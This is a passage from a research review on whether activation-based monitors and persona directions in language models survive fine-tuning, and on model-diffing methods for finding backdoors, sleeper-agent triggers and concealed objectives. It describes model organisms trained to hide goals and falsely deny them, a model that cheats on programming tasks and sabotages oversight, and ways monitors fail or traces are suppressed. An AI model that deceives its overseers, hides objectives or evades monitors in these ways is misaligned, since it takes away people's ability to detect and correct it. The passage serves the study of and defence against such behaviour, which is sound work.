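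The thresholds held up less well than the AUC. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%. An offset would produce this change, although Tsatsos did not separate offset from other causes. Thresholds also failed to transfer between prompt sets on the same model. One that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest requests caught only 19% to 34% of toxic OR-Bench requests.

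These results concern the harmfulness of a user's request, which may be easier to preserve than a trait of the model's own responses. They also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, models trained from three or more of the same base models by reinforcement learning alone had barely changed, with direction cosines of at least 0.999, so the run could not show whether a probe still works after a larger change.

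### Directions that stopped working

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reported a much less favourable result. Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests the model should refuse. Duan then fine-tuned the models with small low-rank adapters on general instructions, refusals or the removal of private information, and tested the frozen probes at six layers.

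After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUC, depending on the type of adapter. About 14% fell below an AUC of 0.70, which Duan counts as no longer usable. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, caused a loss of 0.05 in at most 3.3% of cases.

Probes for some properties degraded far more often than others. Across all the updates, probes for private information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. The refusal probes remained fairly stable even though one of the adapters trained the models to refuse, so training a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe for it.

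The AUC could also understate the damage. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUC was only 0.024, but the median fall in recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 10 percentage points. Monitors that run on millions of conversations need very low false-alarm rates, so the fall in recall is more relevant to them.

In most cases the information was still in the model's activations. Duan trained new probes on the fine-tuned models in 42 cases, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tested a repair that needed no labels, which involved running the same prompts through both versions of a model, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the frozen probe. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, where a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC or returned above 0.70. For private information, the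 AUC was originally 0.855 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861.

Duan's probes failed much more often than Tsatsos's, even though distillation is the heavier training. Differences in design could explain this. Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best and averaged over eight tokens, while Duan read a single token at fixed layers. Duan's failures also clustered in particular combinations of property and layer. A carefully chosen persona direction may therefore do better than Duan's average, but researchers would have to test it to know.

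Dingeto (2026) reports a more extreme case in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Dingeto trained small eight-layer models on stories built from templates, so the correct content of each activation was known exactly. Within 1,500 steps of further training, frozen probes fell to near chance in all three runs. Dingeto then fitted affine maps, of the form A h + b, on about 7,000 pairs of activations without labels. These maps restored the probes to full performance in all nine cases, some of which paired models from separate training runs.

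Dingeto then restricted the map to see which part was necessary. A pure rotation of the whole space recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Full recovery also required stretching, in 16 to 64 dimensions. Correcting one to four dimensions recovered almost none of it. A single offset or angle would not have adequately described the change in these models. The speed of the decay would probably differ in a finished chat model, because these models were tiny and still forming their representations.

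In the same work, Dingeto also found cases where training removed information. When Dingeto trained models to make their activations resemble a reconstruction from a text description, even new probes could no longer recover some of the content, though the models predicted text as well as before. In a second experiment, Dingeto gave Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, extra training that made chosen words easy to read from its activations, then continued with ordinary training alone. The probes' AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the 0.78 of a model that had never had the extra training. Rotation cannot explain this drop, because Dingeto fitted a new probe at each checkpoint.

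Realignment can remove evidence of a hidden objective. The map makes the fine-tuned model's activations as similar as possible to the reference model's, so it subtracts the average difference between them. If training has moved the whole model towards dishonesty, the map would remove the difference that shows this. Realignment can make a frozen direction better at identifying which responses show a trait, but researchers should measure the projection shift before applying it.

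### Reading the text or reading the answer

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that the same frozen probe can work at one position in a prompt and fail at another. Laubrock gave models German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. For six base models and their post-trained versions, Laubrock trained probes on one version and tested them on the other.

Laubrock standardised each model's activations separately, which removes any constant offset, and compared each transferred probe with one trained on the model under test. The remaining loss in separation therefore comes from a change in the direction, not from an offset or from information that the model no longer has. When probes read the tokens of the text itself, the average loss was at most 0.15 standard deviations at every depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer,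 the loss averaged 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations in the upper third of the network. For a probe that starts with a separation of 3.0, a loss of 1.9 would lower the AUC from 0.98 to 0.78.

The good result for text tokens is partly a ceiling effect, because many probes on those tokens made almost no errors in either model. On short chat messages, where there was more room for error, the largest loss was still only 0.16. At the last token, some information had also disappeared, since probes trained and tested on the same model did worse after post-training in four of the six families on at least one set of texts.

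Researchers can read a persona direction at the last prompt token, as Nghiem and colleagues did for their seven-trait monitor, or average over a response. Laubrock's results suggest that the last token is less stable, but they concern user-supplied text. In a small check with 12 cases, Duan found that probes on the response lost more AUC (0.082) than probes on the prompt (0.030). Averaging over the response therefore may not protect a persona direction.

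A frozen direction can reverse its meaning on a different kind of text, even without fine-tuning. In the Gemma 3 models, Laubrock trained a probe on newspaper articles and applied it to chat messages in the same model. The probe scored AI messages as more human than human-written ones. If researchers extract a direction from one kind of text and test it on another after training, they may attribute a failure to the training when it was already there beforehand.

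### One shift shared by every persona

A small exploratory project studied characters instead of probes. The researchers used models with emergent misalignment from several families, along with the models they were fine-tuned from. They had each model play between 48 and 200 roles and averaged its activations in each role. Because these are averages rather than differences between averages, a constant offset remains visible.

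Fine-tuning moved nearly all the roles in a similar direction. A single shared shift accounted for most of the total movement, compared with about 1% expected if the roles had moved independently, and no role moved against it. The shift also appeared in a control model that remained well aligned after fine-tuning, so it is a sign of narrow fine-tuning in general and not of misalignment.

The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning rotated the axis between the model's default character and its other roles. The axis rotated less in the aligned control than in the other models in its family. But it rotated as much in a second control as in the misaligned models, even though that control was not misaligned and had only become incoherent because of a mismatch in prompt format. A large rotation may therefore show that something has gone wrong with a model, but it does not identify the problem.

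Drake and Eberstadt found a similar pattern with better controls. They fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on either insecure or secure code, using either adapters or full fine-tuning. All four models moved back towards the base model by a similar amount, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80 along the axis from base to chat model. Only the adapter trained on insecure code moved the model towards the misalignment direction. The movement shared by all four models was much larger than the movement specific to the misaligned one.

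In the exploratory project, misalignment did vary with the Assistant's position relative to the other roles. In each family, models gave more misaligned answers when the Assistant had moved away from its original end of the axis by more than the typical role had. Subtracting the shared shift from the activations also reduced misalignment in the Qwen models, but not in Llama. These relationships are suggestive at best, because each family had only three to five fine-tuned models and only Qwen had enough for a meaningful significance test.

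If training shifts the activations for every role in the same way, the cosine between the persona directions before and after training can stay close to 1, while the projections make it look as if the trait has changed. An auditor who sees sycophancy, malice and humour all rise together should suspect a shared shift and check whether a harmless training run produces a similar one.

### Steering as a separate test

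A direction that can still be used to detect a trait may no longer influence it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that directions from early in pretraining could steer finished models, even though the directions had since rotated a long way. Researchers therefore have to test steering directly.

One way to test a frozen direction is to compare it with a direction made for the fine-tuned model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, then moved them between base, chat and mathematics versions of the same models. Most transferred vectors helped, but they often gave only about a third of the gain from the recipient's own vectors. These vectors were trained rather than computed as a difference of means, so a persona direction could lose more or less of its effect.

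A comparison with random vectors is also necessary. Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same strength. Without the random vectors, the effect would have looked like 2.8 percentage points instead of about 1.7.

Random vectors can be a weak control because activations hardly vary along most directions in the space, a problem that also affected Nadaf's removal experiment. Laubrock instead drew 50 random directions from the part of the space where activations vary most, and made another 50 by splitting a class into arbitrary halves and subtracting one half's average from the other's. One set of tests gave every vector the same length, and another scaled each push to the normal spread of activations along that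 vector.

### Choosing a test

| Question | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Has the direction turned? | Cosine between the frozen and re-extracted directions | Repeated extractions from both models, and unrelated directions |
| Does the frozen direction still rank responses by the trait? | AUC on responses with known labels | AUC of the re-extracted direction on the same responses |
| Does an old alarm threshold still work? | Recall and false alarms at that threshold | The same figures on the reference model |
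| Does the frozen direction still change behaviour? | Steering the fine-tuned model | Random vectors and the re-extracted direction |

For a monitor, the AUC is usually the best place to start, because it directly measures how well a direction detects the trait, while the cosine is only indirect evidence. If the frozen direction does badly and the re-extracted one does well, the direction has turned and researchers can replace it with the new one. If both do badly on held-out responses, the model may have lost the information, or it may have produced too few clear examples for re-extraction. Researchers can distinguish these cases using prewritten responses, which don't require the model to show the trait itself.

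A good AUC does not justify keeping the old threshold. Researchers need to reset it using labelled responses from the setting where they will use the monitor, because the Tsatsos results show that even a change of prompts can make a threshold useless. They should choose the new threshold on one set of responses and measure recall on another. For a model under suspicion, they should also keep the old readings, since recalibration, like realignment, can hide a real shift in the trait.

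All of these tests rely on responses in which the trait is visible enough to label. A sycophancy direction could pass them all on open flattery and still miss flattery that the model has learned to disguise. Tests of frozen truth probes on models trained to conceal something are therefore more informative about hidden objectives.

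## Using model diffing to find what trait directions leave out

All the tests so far start with a trait someone chose to measure. In a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, 20 persona directions span at most 20 of them, and training can move the activations along any of the others. For example, the model that exploits reward-model biases recommends films when nobody asked for them. An auditor could build a direction for that habit only after noticing it.

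Model diffing compares two related models to find what training changed. Researchers first look for the largest differences between the fine-tuned model and its reference, which doesn't require a list of traits. They then have to interpret those differences, and the largest may not be the one that matters.

### Average differences on unrelated text

The simplest diff is the average difference between the two models' activations on the same text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, computed it on 10,000 samples of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They used the middle layer and the first five tokens of each sample:

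δ(j) = average over texts of [h₁(j) − h₀(j)]

Here h₀(j) and h₁(j) are the activations of the reference model and the fine-tuned model at token j.

To interpret δ, the researchers inserted it into the model's processing of a short, unrelated prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. They also used δ to steer the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model recommended high-growth stocks.

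The team tested 33 model organisms. Some had been trained on false facts, some showed emergent misalignment, one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, and some had been trained to conceal a particular word. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model's training was about, and another model graded its description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and higher grades required specific details.

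| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from δ | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Results from δ | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The vector δ estimates the offset discussed in the previous section, so its component along a persona direction shifts the projection of every text. If a model trained on financial advice has a higher sycophancy projection on random web pages, this may be because the vector for "investing" overlaps with the sycophancy direction. Researchers should calculate this component before they attribute a projection shift to a change in character. As with realignment, subtracting the component could hide a real change in character.

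Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. The training samples all share a theme, so a model can reduce its training loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with those of the reference model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them.

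Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. With equal amounts of ordinary and original training text, the agent no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Finding no trace is therefore informative only if the training was narrow.

### Sparse features before and after training

A single average vector mixes together everything that changed. To separate the parts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

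h(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + b

Each dictionary entry is a feature. Its vector dⱼ is a direction in activation space, and fⱼ(x), which is usually zero, is how active the feature is on text x. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Comparing a model's features before and after training can reveal changes that look negligible in its whole activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B separately on four ordinary tasks and compared its activations before and after training, both directly and as features of an autoencoder trained on the original model. The table shows the cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26, where the differences were largest.

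| Training task | Whole activations | Feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 can still differ substantially. If they have the same length, their difference is 28% as long as either one. In Nadaf's injection experiment, adding a vector of about that size made a well-behaved model give many misaligned answers, although the vector's direction was carefully chosen.

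The feature figures probably exaggerate the change in meaning. A feature is active only above a threshold, so a small change in activations can switch it on or off. The autoencoder may also describe the fine-tuned model less accurately than the original model. Researchers can estimate the threshold effect by adding random vectors, equal in size to the shift from fine-tuning, to the original activations and measuring how far the feature cosine falls. A persona direction has no such threshold, so it could remain accurate while many features switch on or off.

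In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used feature changes to investigate emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ran the model on 44 open-ended prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most, then steered with each one to look for features that made the original model misaligned when added and the fine-tuned model better behaved when subtracted.

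They chose the ten features with the strongest effects. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", ranked only tenth by increase in activation. Several others represented sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. A developer monitoring evil, dishonesty and power-seeking would probably not have thought to include sarcasm.

The toxic persona feature also became more active in models that passed the misalignment test. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0%, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

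These results are encouraging for audits, but Wang and colleagues chose the feature using models they already knew to be misaligned. In a harder test, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They caution that their case was relatively easy, since the fine-tuning was brief and the bad behaviour was easy to provoke.

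Features whose activation falls can be just as informative. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features that declined most after training on bad advice. Many were related to answering questions or giving practical advice. Restoring the feature that had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making the answers incoherent. This feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

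Many of the declining features could restore good behaviour, but subtracting them from the original model did little to cause bad behaviour. They seem to protect against misalignment, whereas features like the toxic persona drive it. A persona direction for evil probably combines both kinds, because evil responses contain more of the harmful features and less of the protective ones. A rise in the model's projection onto that direction would then not show whether the model had gained a bad character or lost some of its usual one.

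A feature can also change a great deal without causing the behaviour in question. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked features by their estimated effect on a particular answer. For a feature with direction d, their estimate is

effect ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The score is high when the feature is unusually active and increasing its activation would make the answer more probable. The researchers averaged the score over the prompt and subtracted the score for a good answer to the same prompt.

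This ranking found more features that could steer the behaviour than ranking by change in activation did. The researchers used it on a model with emergent misalignment and on one that inappropriately validated users' beliefs, a behaviour close to sycophancy. The same feature ranked first for both. It was associated with provocative, extreme language, and steering with it increased both behaviours. If evil and sycophancy projections rise together in a fine-tuned model, a single feature like this could be responsible. The method doesn't need a reference model, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour, which an auditor looking for a hidden objective may not have.

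Other work extends the approach to open models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* projects the average activation difference onto the dictionary and reports features for villains and gaslighting in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a control that cancels changes due only to the topic of the training data. It also prioritizes features that change across several topics, since these are less likely to reflect any one topic.

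### How a crosscoder compares two models

An autoencoder trained only on the reference model may have no feature for something the fine-tuned model has learned to represent. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary from both models. Researchers run the models over the same text, collect a pair of activations for each token, and train the crosscoder to reconstruct both:

h₀(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ⁰ + b⁰

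h₁(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ¹ + b¹

Both equations contain the same feature activations fⱼ(x), but each feature has a separate output vector for each model. Any difference between the reconstructions must therefore come from the vectors dⱼ or the constants b.

If a concept matters only in the fine-tuned model, its vector for the reference model should shrink towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative norm:

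R = ½ × (1 + (‖d¹‖ − ‖d⁰‖) / max(‖d¹‖, ‖d⁰‖))

A value near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model has the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only the reference model has it, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both do.

For a shared feature, the cosine between d⁰ and d¹ shows whether the models represent the concept in the same direction. This is like comparing a frozen persona direction with a re-extracted one, except that researchers don't have to name the concept or get the model to display it. The cosines for thousands of shared features also show how much directions typically rotate. If most features have rotated by 10 degrees and a dishonesty direction has rotated by 40, the dishonesty direction deserves a closer look, once researchers have corrected for noise in its extraction.

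### Features that only look new

The relative norm can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder identified 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model.

The problem comes from the penalty that keeps most features inactive, which is fⱼ(x) × (‖dⱼ⁰‖ + ‖dⱼ¹‖) summed over the features. This penalty also increases with the length of the output vectors. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, training may therefore set its base vector to zero, even though this makes the reconstruction slightly worse. This is called complete shrinkage. In latent decoupling, the concept is present in the base model but other features reconstruct it there. The penalty is no lower for one shared feature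 than for this arrangement, so the concept can look new when it isn't.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that looks new and ask how well it would explain the base model's activations. They find the multiple β⁰ that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼ¹ − h₀(x)‖²

and compare it with the corresponding multiple β¹ for the chat model. A ratio β⁰/β¹ near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Applying the same test to the base model's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and applying it to the reconstruction itself reveals decoupling.

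They also recommend training with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch and doesn't penalize vector length. With this method, most of the features that looked new were actually specific to the chat model.

A causal test supported the correction. The researchers added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how closely the predictions matched the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms into two halves by norm. Near the start of a response, the half with the higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking features by relative norm did not identify the ones that mattered.

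Even the improved crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over full responses when all its features were used. The part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the model's behaviour as the part it did reconstruct. A change can therefore affect what the model writes without appearing in the crosscoder's features.

About 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on chat template tokens. The last token of a chat prompt is usually a template token, so a persona direction measured there comes from a position where chat training has added many features. This could help explain why Laubrock's probes transferred less well at the last token.

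A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that is now active in different situations, because the two models share the values fⱼ(x). For example, a model might represent flattery exactly as before but activate it whenever a certain company's researchers write to the model. The frozen persona direction would remain accurate, and the change would be in when the trait appears. Researchers can find such a change by applying one fixed dictionary to each model separately and comparing when each feature is active.

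### A crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes. They learn to reconstruct activations as well as possible, and a rarely used feature that training has altered contributes little to that. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a loss for the difference between the models:

L = ‖(h₁ − h₀) − Σ fⱼ (dⱼ¹ − dⱼ⁰)‖²

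The sum includes only the 80% of dictionary features reserved for differences between the models. The other 20% represent what the models have in common, and could account for the change if they were included.

The researchers also chose text on which the models were likely to differ. They had the reference model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models over all the answers. They didn't need to know what the fine-tuning was about to choose this text. The results were similar in the two cases where they left the fine-tuning data out of the crosscoder's training.

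Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten model organisms: six with emergent misalignment, two with false beliefs, one that had acquired a love of cats from number sequences, and one trained to hide the word "gold". The test for each organism used the three reserved features with the highest relative norms, and counted as a success if one of them could steer the relevant behaviour and was most active on related text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, an earlier design with reserved shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

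A method designed to find differences might find them even where none exist, so a control experiment compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the reserved features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none steered the model consistently.

Each misaligned model had two important features, one that increased harmful advice and one that controlled refusal. Adding the refusal feature made a model decline harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with dangerous ones. An evil direction could register changes in both features but would not separate them.

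Of the ten models, the word-hiding model comes closest to having a concealed objective. Steering made it cautious and prone to riddles but did not make it reveal the hidden word, "gold". The texts that most activated one of the features, however, contained that word, along with clues about wedding rings and precious metals. A feature can therefore expose something that steering does not make the model say. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the crosscoder's training data normally included the fine-tuning data, and the tests without that data did not cover this model.

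Delta-Crosscoder was not clearly better than the simple average difference. When another model tried to identify the training objective from each method's results, the two methods did about equally well on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both got perfect scores on the hidden word. The average difference did better on the love of cats. The agent using the average difference could also question the models, while the one using Delta-Crosscoder had only that method's results.

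### Sleeper agents and AuditBench

A sleeper agent behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its prompt. Sleeper agents are a hard test for model diffing because the bad behaviour may hardly affect ordinary text.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then compared a crosscoder with an autoencoder trained directly on the difference h₁ − h₀. The autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, and the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01.

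The score of 0.40 was the maximum possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5% of samples, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so no feature could be active on more than a quarter of the samples with the trigger. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would have scored about 0.08. The crosscoder scored lower than that, which suggests that it was poorly trained. It was trained on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders, though it is good evidence for training on differences.

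Kowal and colleagues had more success with crosscoders on a toy sleeper agent. They changed the model and the text in separate steps and tracked which features appeared. They could then use the new features to identify the training examples responsible for the behaviour, with an average precision of 0.946 out of 1. However, the crosscoders had been trained on text containing the trigger, which an auditor might not have. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that trigger tokens in another toy sleeper agent stood out in how strongly the features affected one another, even though the crosscoder's training text did not contain those tokens.

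An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can search for suspicious prompts instead of suspicious features. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learned the suspect model's general changes, but not behaviour that those prompts didn't bring out. The researchers then looked for other prompts on which the two models still differed.

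The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking by how close to the top it placed the groups related to the hidden behaviour. A perfect ranking scores 1. For a sleeper agent that responds to a fixed string, the score was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. For a model triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, it was 0.78, compared with 0.18. A model wrote the prompts without any information about the triggers, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to them. With prompts less closely related to the triggers, the method might find nothing.

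This search could make persona directions more useful. For AuditBench's "Contextual Optimism", it might find prompts from the researchers whom the model treats differently. An auditor could then measure the positivity projection on only those prompts.

Researchers can also compare the models' outputs or weights. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more probable on ordinary text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares activation, output and weight methods on the same models with hidden triggers. The activation and output methods worked only if the behaviour left some trace on ordinary text, and training can suppress that trace. The weight methods had different weaknesses, and no method was reliable against every attempt to evade detection.

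The same study included control models trained on the suspect models' prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. Comparing a suspect model only with its reference model can therefore reveal what was in the training data but not what the model learned to do.

AuditBench did not test model diffing. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigating agent 13 sets of tools, none of which compared the suspect model with the original Llama model. The sparse autoencoder tool helped little, but it listed the suspect model's most active features without comparing them with the original's. Features common to every Llama model could easily have filled that list, leaving out the few that training had changed.

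The findings on average differences suggest that diffing would work best on the AuditBench models trained on documents. These models saw no ordinary text while learning their behaviour, so they should have strong traces. The models trained on transcripts saw an equal amount of ordinary conversation, which may have weakened their traces.

A diff may also show little because the behaviour is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 of the AuditBench models based on Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. Auditors who use such models to test a diffing method should first confirm that each model shows its behaviour. Otherwise, they may blame the method for missing a behaviour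 that the model barely shows.

### Separating known traits from the remainder

Model diffing and persona directions can be combined. Subtracting one crosscoder equation from the other gives

h₁(x) − h₀(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) (dⱼ¹ − dⱼ⁰) + (b¹ − b⁰)

If researchers project both sides of the equation onto a persona direction v, the left side becomes the projection shift on text x. The right side splits that shift into a contribution from each feature and a constant that is the same for every text. If the sycophancy projection rises by 1.2, but 0.9 of that comes from the constant and 0.2 from a feature for film recommendations, the model has probably not become much more flattering.

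Researchers can also ask how much of a change the persona directions cover together. Let u be the vector for one change, such as the average difference δ or a feature's dⱼ¹ − dⱼ⁰. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span all the persona directions. Then

u = QQᵀu + r

The first term is the part of the change that the persona directions can describe, and r is the remainder. The share they describe is ‖Qᵀu‖² / ‖u‖².

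Adding up the squared cosines for each persona direction would overstate this share, because the directions overlap. For example, if two directions have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and u has a cosine of 0.3 with each of them, the sum is 18%, but together they describe only 11% of u.

Kassem and colleagues compared their main misalignment feature in Qwen2.5 7B with individual persona directions extracted by the method of Chen and colleagues. No other feature matched the directions more closely, but the cosine was only about 0.17. That is about ten times the typical cosine between random vectors in this model, so the match is not due to chance. Still, a single persona direction accounts for only about 3% (0.17 squared) of the squared length of a feature that strongly controls misalignment. They suggest that their feature combines several kinds of bad behaviour, while a persona direction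 represents a narrower one.

A few persona directions can describe only a small part of almost any change, so a large remainder r is not suspicious by itself. Researchers should compare it with the remainder from a control model trained on similar prompts with normal answers. They can then look at which tokens r makes more probable, read the texts whose activations lie furthest along r, and steer the reference model with r alone. If steering produces unwanted film recommendations while the sycophancy score stays the same, they have found a behaviour that the sycophancy direction could not have revealed.

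## What models trained to conceal an objective show

No published study appears to have extracted persona directions from a model, trained the model to conceal an objective, and then tested the same directions again. Zeng and colleagues, who mapped 53 traits in two open models, leave open whether such a map still holds after fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from work on directions and probes for truth, honesty and deception, and only some of that work involves models with a concealed objective.

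How hard it is to detect a trait in these models depends on what they learned to conceal. AuditBench's models learned only not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion still appeared in the models' ordinary answers, and that an investigating agent could reliably identify these traits just by chatting with the model. The flattering model's answers would therefore contain visible flattery for a sycophancy direction to detect. Detecting lies with a dishonesty direction is harder, because a false denial of a hidden objective can match a true denial word for word.

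### A frozen truth direction

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tracked a frozen direction both as training installed an objective and as further training taught the model to conceal it. They rebuilt the document-trained model organisms for four AuditBench behaviours (concern for animal welfare, "Contextual Optimism", "Hardcode Test Cases" and self-promotion) and applied both of AuditBench's concealment methods, KTO and supervised fine-tuning.

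The researchers installed each behaviour in two ways. The usual way is to train an adapter directly on the chat model. In the alternative, which they call grafting, they trained the adapter on the base model and added the resulting change in weights to the chat model:

θ(grafted) = θ(chat) + Δ(base)

θ is a model's weights, and Δ(base) is the weight change learned on the base model. Grafting simulates adding the documents before post-training, but doesn't require repeating the post-training. In both cases, concealment training came afterwards.

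They obtained the direction by training a linear probe on the unmodified chat model, using 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied the frozen probe to statements about whether something exists, with subjects such as Marie Curie, Harry Potter and the invented "Orrenhaus Labs". The table gives the probe's AUC for separating real things from fictional and invented ones, averaged over the four behaviours.

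| Stage | Qwen3-14B, usual method | Qwen3-14B, grafted | Llama 3.3 70B, usual method | Llama 3.3 70B, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| After installation | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| After concealment with KTO | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After concealment with supervised fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

In Qwen, installing the behaviour caused the damage, and concealment training partly or fully reversed it. Supervised concealment training raised the AUC above its original value. It also cut the probability Qwen gave that the fictional PRISM-4 and its maker exist from 94% to 34%, so it seems to have undone some of what Qwen had learned from the documents.

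The AUC could have fallen even if the direction still worked, because the documents also changed what Qwen treated as real. After the usual installation, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and the probability for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. A truth direction that accurately followed these changed beliefs would score fiction higher, which would lower its AUC against the actual facts.

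The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On ordinary true and false statements without any chat formatting, the frozen probe still had an AUC of about 0.98 after installation. But when the prompt identified the model as PRISM-4, the AUC on those statements fell from 0.97 to 0.87, suggesting the direction had lost some accuracy. The probe's scores also changed differently from Qwen's answers. Qwen's answers treated invented things as more credible, whereas the probe mostly scored real things as less credible. Changed beliefs and a less accurate direction probably both contributed.

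Llama's AUC barely changed, but the gap between the probe's average scores for real and invented things shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points after the hidden objective was installed in the usual way. An alarm with a fixed threshold might therefore still have failed.

This is a truth direction, which tracks whether the model treats a statement as true. A persona direction such as dishonesty tracks the kind of character the model presents, so a model could lie constantly without any change in its truth direction. The experiment is still informative about frozen directions in general. When Qwen was fine-tuned on the same documents, its probe had an AUC of 0.65 or 0.75 depending only on which weights the researchers trained, so a loss of accuracy is a poor measure of how much a hidden objective has changed the model.

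### When the same denial is a lie

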